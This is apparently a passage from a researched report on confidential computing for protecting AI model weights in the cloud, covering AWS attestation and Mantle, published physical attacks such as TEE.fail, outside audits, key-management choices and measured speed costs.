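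In 2025, AWS took a different approach for AI by bringing its enclaves' attestation to ordinary machines, under the name EC2 instance attestation. In a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, AWS product manager William Yap explains that customers wanted GPUs, storage and fast networks, and that an enclave with all of these would look much like an ordinary machine. He says the feature works on many of AWS's GPU machines and on those with Trainium2.

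The model owner first builds an "Attestable AMI", a disk image that the machine will start from. It should contain only the software needed to run the model, with no remote login and with storage that nobody can modify. The build tool produces a hash of the image. When the machine starts, a virtual security chip called NitroTPM measures what the machine has loaded, and the machine sends a signed report to KMS. If the measurements match the original hash, KMS releases the key in a form that only this machine can decrypt, and the machine can then use the key to decrypt the weights.

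This is close to the attested key release that NVIDIA describes, except that AWS's Nitro System signs the report, and no signature traces back to a chipmaker. A model owner can use the report to check that the right image started and that neither the owner's staff nor a business partner's can get in. The report can't independently show that AWS is keeping its promise, because a dishonest AWS could sign a false one.

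Customers who use KMS also rely on AWS to check the report and guard the key. If they use an outside key service instead, they have to build the check themselves, and that service still relies on AWS's signature. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* presents Attestable AMIs as a way to keep out the customer's staff, which is the purpose they serve best.

### The missing encryption between AI chips

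In its April 2024 statement, AWS set out three principles for secure AI infrastructure. The operator must be unable to access customers' AI data, including weights. Customers must be able to load weights into the hardware while keeping those weights inaccessible to their own users and software. And AWS must protect communication between the AI chips and encrypt "all externally accessible links".

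AWS said at the time that Nitro met the first principle and that enclaves with KMS met the second. Instance attestation has since made the second more practical for large models. AWS planned to meet the third with a system it was developing with NVIDIA, which would combine the GB200 NVL72, a rack of linked Blackwell GPUs, with Nitro and AWS's networking technology. AWS said that Trainium2 would also support end-to-end encryption.

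AWS now rents Blackwell and Trainium2 machines, but there is no clear public sign that it has delivered the encrypted links. Its current list of confidential computing features doesn't mention them. Wilson's 2026 timeline of Nitro milestones includes enclaves, NitroTPM, instance attestation and the Isolation Engine, but not encryption between accelerators. AWS may have added it without announcing it, so a model owner who plans to spread weights across many chips should ask which links AWS encrypts and who holds the keys.

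### Mantle

AWS also runs other companies' models itself through a service called Bedrock, where the model's developer doesn't rent or control the machine. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes Mantle, the newest software for running models on Bedrock, as giving AWS staff no way to sign in to the underlying computers or read customers' prompts and the models' answers. AWS left out all remote login tools and accepts only signed software updates. The parts of Mantle that handle weights also use NitroTPM attestation.

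AWS's no-access promise for Mantle mostly covers the people who send prompts. AWS writes that no operator, including the model's developer, can access their data, but it makes no promise as explicit about weights. It also doesn't say whether developers can check the attestation reports themselves. A developer that offers a model through Bedrock would need to check them to confirm which software is handling its weights, and AWS would still sign the reports.

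## What do these protections leave out, and what do they cost in speed?

A security product's threat model states which attacks it is meant to stop. The chipmakers behind Azure's and Google's confidential machines exclude from their threat models several attacks that a cloud operator could carry out. No cloud product can fully protect a model owner from mistakes or betrayal by people inside the owner's company. In published tests, confidential mode slowed models by about 1% to almost 40%.

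### What the chipmakers exclude

Physical attacks are the most important exclusion for model weights. AMD excludes them from SEV-SNP's threat model, and Intel likewise excludes devices that tap a server's memory. NVIDIA has a narrower exclusion, for attackers who open the chip package. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU's threat model includes attackers who intercept traffic between the CPU and GPU or pull the GPU out of its slot. The CPU and its memory are therefore easier physical targets than the GPU.

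The chipmakers also exclude some side channels, indirect clues to what a program is doing, such as how long a step takes or which parts of memory it uses. Researchers have used the host to trace memory access by confidential VMs on Intel TDX. AMD's response, *TDXRay*, says such techniques are already known and fall outside SEV-SNP's threat model. It advises developers to use "constant-time" code, whose timing does not depend on secret data. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA closes some side channels itself by restricting the GPU's precise timers and disabling detailed profiling of its programs in confidential mode.

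Copying hundreds of gigabytes of weights through a side channel would probably be impractical. But an operator that already stores the encrypted weights file needs only the decryption key, which is typically 32 bytes.

Denial of service is out of scope too, because the operator can always switch the machine off.

Customers remain responsible for faults in their own software, as NVIDIA's March 2026 reference design warns. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists many places where such faults can occur, including the Linux kernel, machine learning libraries such as PyTorch, and the code that reads incoming data. The guide recommends putting as little third-party software as possible inside the TEE.

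### Cheap physical attacks

In 2025, researchers showed that physical attacks on these technologies cost far less than many people had assumed. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, says its team extracted sensitive data from protected servers with a device costing less than 50 euros. The attack, Battering RAM, works against AMD SEV, which protects whole virtual machines, and Intel SGX, an older technology that protects single programs. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that Battering RAM and a similar attack, WireTap, were specific to Xeon servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

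In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, which extended this kind of attack to servers with the newer DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) says a hobbyist could build the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its system software, and a cloud operator has both.

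The attack affects both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including recent AMD processors with an added defence against earlier attacks. Intel's notice lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6. Google's A3 machines appear to be in this group. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test report from the Greek security company CENSUS, identifies their processors as Sapphire Rapids, Intel's name for the fourth generation.

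The worst result for model owners is that attestation can be forged. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that Intel uses to vouch for a machine, even though Intel's checks rated that machine as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign attestation reports for a computer with no protection. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, which let them run GPU workloads outside any TEE while appearing to be protected. They do not report extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU, but a thief using these methods could still obtain the key to the weights from a key service.

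Intel replied that the research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope. It gave a similar answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a notice that credits a KU Leuven researcher and probably concerns Battering RAM. CyberInsider reports that NVIDIA acknowledged the TEE.fail findings, but NVIDIA does not appear to have published a response.

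Existing servers will probably stay vulnerable. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that no update can change how current processors encrypt memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack.

Chipmakers do try to stop attacks that work through software alone, and they can often fix the underlying flaws with updates. Such flaws still turn up, though. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that researchers had found a way for a malicious host to defeat SEV-SNP without physical access to the server.

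### Why the operator's physical access matters

A cloud company owns the building and the hardware, chooses the technicians who repair the servers, and can take a server out of service without letting the customer see what happens to it next. Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, and conclude that users "must ensure they trust their cloud", although many customers buy confidential computing to avoid needing that trust.

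Microsoft and Google do not appear to have published a specific response to the 2025 attacks. Guards and locked rooms keep outsiders away from the servers, and strict supervision could stop a single dishonest technician. But the cloud company runs those controls itself, so they offer little protection if its management, or a government that can compel it, wants the weights. The same applies to AWS customers, since NCC Group's review of Nitro excluded physical security.

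Since TEE.fail, some services outside the big clouds have started to check where a machine is, or to accept only processors known to be in secure buildings. These checks can stop a stranger from passing off a doctored server at home as a trustworthy one, but they can't stop the company that runs the secure building from doctoring the servers inside.

### What two outside examinations found

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined how an H100's confidential mode works in practice. NVIDIA publishes some of its driver code, so the researchers modified that code to record what passed between the driver and the GPU. For the closed-source parts, they intercepted calls to software libraries and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They used a single H100 with a confidential VM on an AMD server.

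The researchers identified six paths by which data moves between the VM and the GPU. Apart from the readable command metadata, they found weaknesses in how the system erases GPU memory that a program no longer needs. The driver signs its erase commands, so the operator can't alter them unnoticed, but the signal that erasure has finished is unprotected, so the operator could tamper with it. Some of the queues that direct work on the GPU are also exposed. An attacker might redirect these queues to malicious commands, although the GPU's signature checks may block them.

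NVIDIA keeps the central parts of CUDA closed and has left the roles of the GPU's internal security processors largely undocumented. In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA said that one of these processors sets up confidential mode and performs attestation, but its patents assign those jobs to a different one. Gu and colleagues consider the discrepancy harmless because both processors are inside the protected area, but it shows how little an outsider can check.

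In April 2025, CENSUS tested whether customers could use attestation to verify the CPU and GPU as one protected system on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and H100 GPUs. The basic checks worked. The engineers could predict several of the measurements in the CPU's report. They also rebuilt, from source code, the Intel program that signs these reports and got a matching hash.

Other parts were impossible to verify independently. Intel offered no way to rebuild the TDX module, the software that manages confidential VMs, and Google did not publish the source code of the firmware that starts them. A customer could check that both had the expected hash, but not what the code did. CENSUS also found that Intel could in principle sign a false report, because it can derive the private keys that certify each machine's reports.

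GPU attestation covers the GPU's firmware but not the driver inside the VM, which sets up the encrypted connection. A malicious driver could undermine that connection while the GPU still passes attestation. The model owner therefore has to verify the driver as part of the VM's software, through the CPU's attestation or a protected disk image.

Intel's service for checking the CPU and GPU together did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS had to link two separate checks itself. Intel now documents the combined check and recommends it over checking the GPU alone, but it is unclear whether the combined check works on Google's standard A3 machines. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, but there is no clear public record of which weaknesses NVIDIA has fixed.

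### How weights can leave through the owner's own systems

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a confidential system that would let a model developer run its model in a cloud without sharing the weights with the provider, confirm which program receives them, and audit where they go inside that program. For models with dangerous capabilities, the developer may also want to hide the weights from its own staff, starting with training. The guide sets out design principles and does not say that Anthropic runs Claude this way.

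Attested key release guards against unapproved software, but anyone who can edit the key service's rules can change what counts as approved. A thief who takes over an administrator's account with that access, or an employee who already has it, can grant themselves permission to decrypt the weights without breaking into the TEE.

A program that leaks the weights can also pass attestation if someone has put its hash on the approved list. That person may be dishonest, or may not know that an attacker has tampered with the computers that build the software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that different parties build the program separately from the same source code and compare the results. They also warn owners to withdraw approval from old versions with known flaws, because an attacker could run one to get the key.

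Owners have three places to keep the key, and each has drawbacks:

- The cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but the provider can reach it, and so can anyone who takes over the owner's cloud account.
- A key service on the owner's own computers keeps the provider out. The owner then has to build it securely, check attestation reports correctly and protect its internet connection.
- A key service inside the TEE never exposes the key, but it is hard to build because many TEEs have no permanent storage.

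Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect some risks to remain even in a well-designed system, including undiscovered flaws in the chips, tampering before the hardware reaches the data centre, and advances in codebreaking. A thief could copy the encrypted weights today and wait for a way to decrypt them. The system also can't protect an unencrypted backup that the developer keeps elsewhere.

### Which thieves could these products stop?

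In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND defined five security levels. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, the top two, SL4 and SL5, are for systems that can withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels, provided that the TEE includes protections against physical attacks, the key to the weights is generated and stored inside it, and the code that runs there is specified in advance, audited and signed.

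TDX and SEV-SNP do not meet the condition on physical attacks, according to their makers. Ordinary attested key release does not meet the condition on keys, because the key starts out in a service outside the VM. A model owner could meet the condition on code with enough effort.

Confidential GPUs could still stop many weaker thieves, such as a cloud administrator who has no access to the server room, or a criminal who has taken over the hypervisor. But the 2025 attacks suggest that the GPUs would not be enough on their own against a state that could compel the cloud company or place an agent in its data centre. RAND also recommends that owners of SL5 models employ experts to search for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights, including the confidential computing technology.

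### The cost in speed

Published speed test results vary widely, even on the same chip. The table shows how much lower throughput was in confidential mode than in normal mode. All the tests used Intel TDX.

| Model and task | GPUs | Load | Loss of throughput | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, answering | One H100 | 10 requests per second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering | One H100 | 5 requests per second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
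| Qwen3-8B, answering, standard software | One B200 | 64 requests at once | 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen2.5-72B, answering, patched software | One B200 | 32 requests at once | 1.2% (median) | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), answering | Four B200s | 32 requests at once | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answering | Eight B200s | 32 requests at once | 3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
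| Two models of about 40 billion parameters, training | Eight B200s | Training run | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) report the H100 results in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, based on tests of Google's A3 High. They give the gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the confidential speed, which shows how much extra capacity an owner would need to serve the same traffic. Users also waited longer for an answer to begin, by 22% with Mistral-7B and 28% with the larger Qwen model. With Qwen, the confidential machine reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests, while the normal one kept improving until about 40.

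Asad and Grunseid, who work for a vendor in this market, found much smaller losses in speed on Blackwell when they configured the software well. NVIDIA also reports "minimal performance overheads" in its own test of Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell.

Most of the slowdown comes from communication between the CPU and the GPU, because confidential mode barely affects the GPU's arithmetic. Each command the CPU sends to the GPU is encrypted and takes about 12 microseconds longer. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and each step can require many commands. In one test of a 9-billion-parameter model, the delays from about 185 commands added 2.28 milliseconds to each step, making it about 50% longer.

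That test processed eight requests in one batch. A larger batch takes longer to process but needs about the same number of commands, so the delay makes up a smaller share of the total time. Asad and Grunseid estimate that the slowdown would fall to about 15% at the batch sizes of a commercial service. Software that bundles the commands can remove most of the remaining slowdown.

The 39% loss with Qwen3-8B had a related cause. Normally, the GPU starts on the next token while the CPU is still collecting the previous one. In confidential mode, the standard software made the GPU wait for each encrypted transfer to finish. A patch restored this overlap by moving the transfer into the background.

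When several GPUs share a model, they must also encrypt the data they exchange, which slows those links by about 10–18%. Processing a prompt can require a lot of this traffic, while generating an answer depends more on the GPU's own memory. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the slowdown fell from 14% for 256-token answers to about 1% for 2,048-token answers in single runs.

The way an owner divides the model between GPUs also affects speed. Asad and Grunseid split a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model across eight B200s in a way that reduced the traffic between them. The speed loss was 11% with prompts of about 4,000 tokens and 2% with prompts of about 32,000, because the GPUs did more computing for each exchange with the longer prompts.

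Model size alone therefore predicts little about the slowdown. Wang and colleagues saw a bigger slowdown with their larger model, but they caution that memory use, batching and other settings could explain it. They did not measure which part of the system caused the delay, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap between the H100 and Blackwell tests comes from the hardware.

Loading the weights is much slower in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 GB per second from the CPU to a B200, compared with 51.6 GB per second normally. At those rates, filling the GPU's 183 GB of usable memory would take about 52 seconds instead of less than four. If the whole model fits on the GPUs, the slower transfers matter only at startup, but if the owner keeps part of it in ordinary memory, they would slow every answer.
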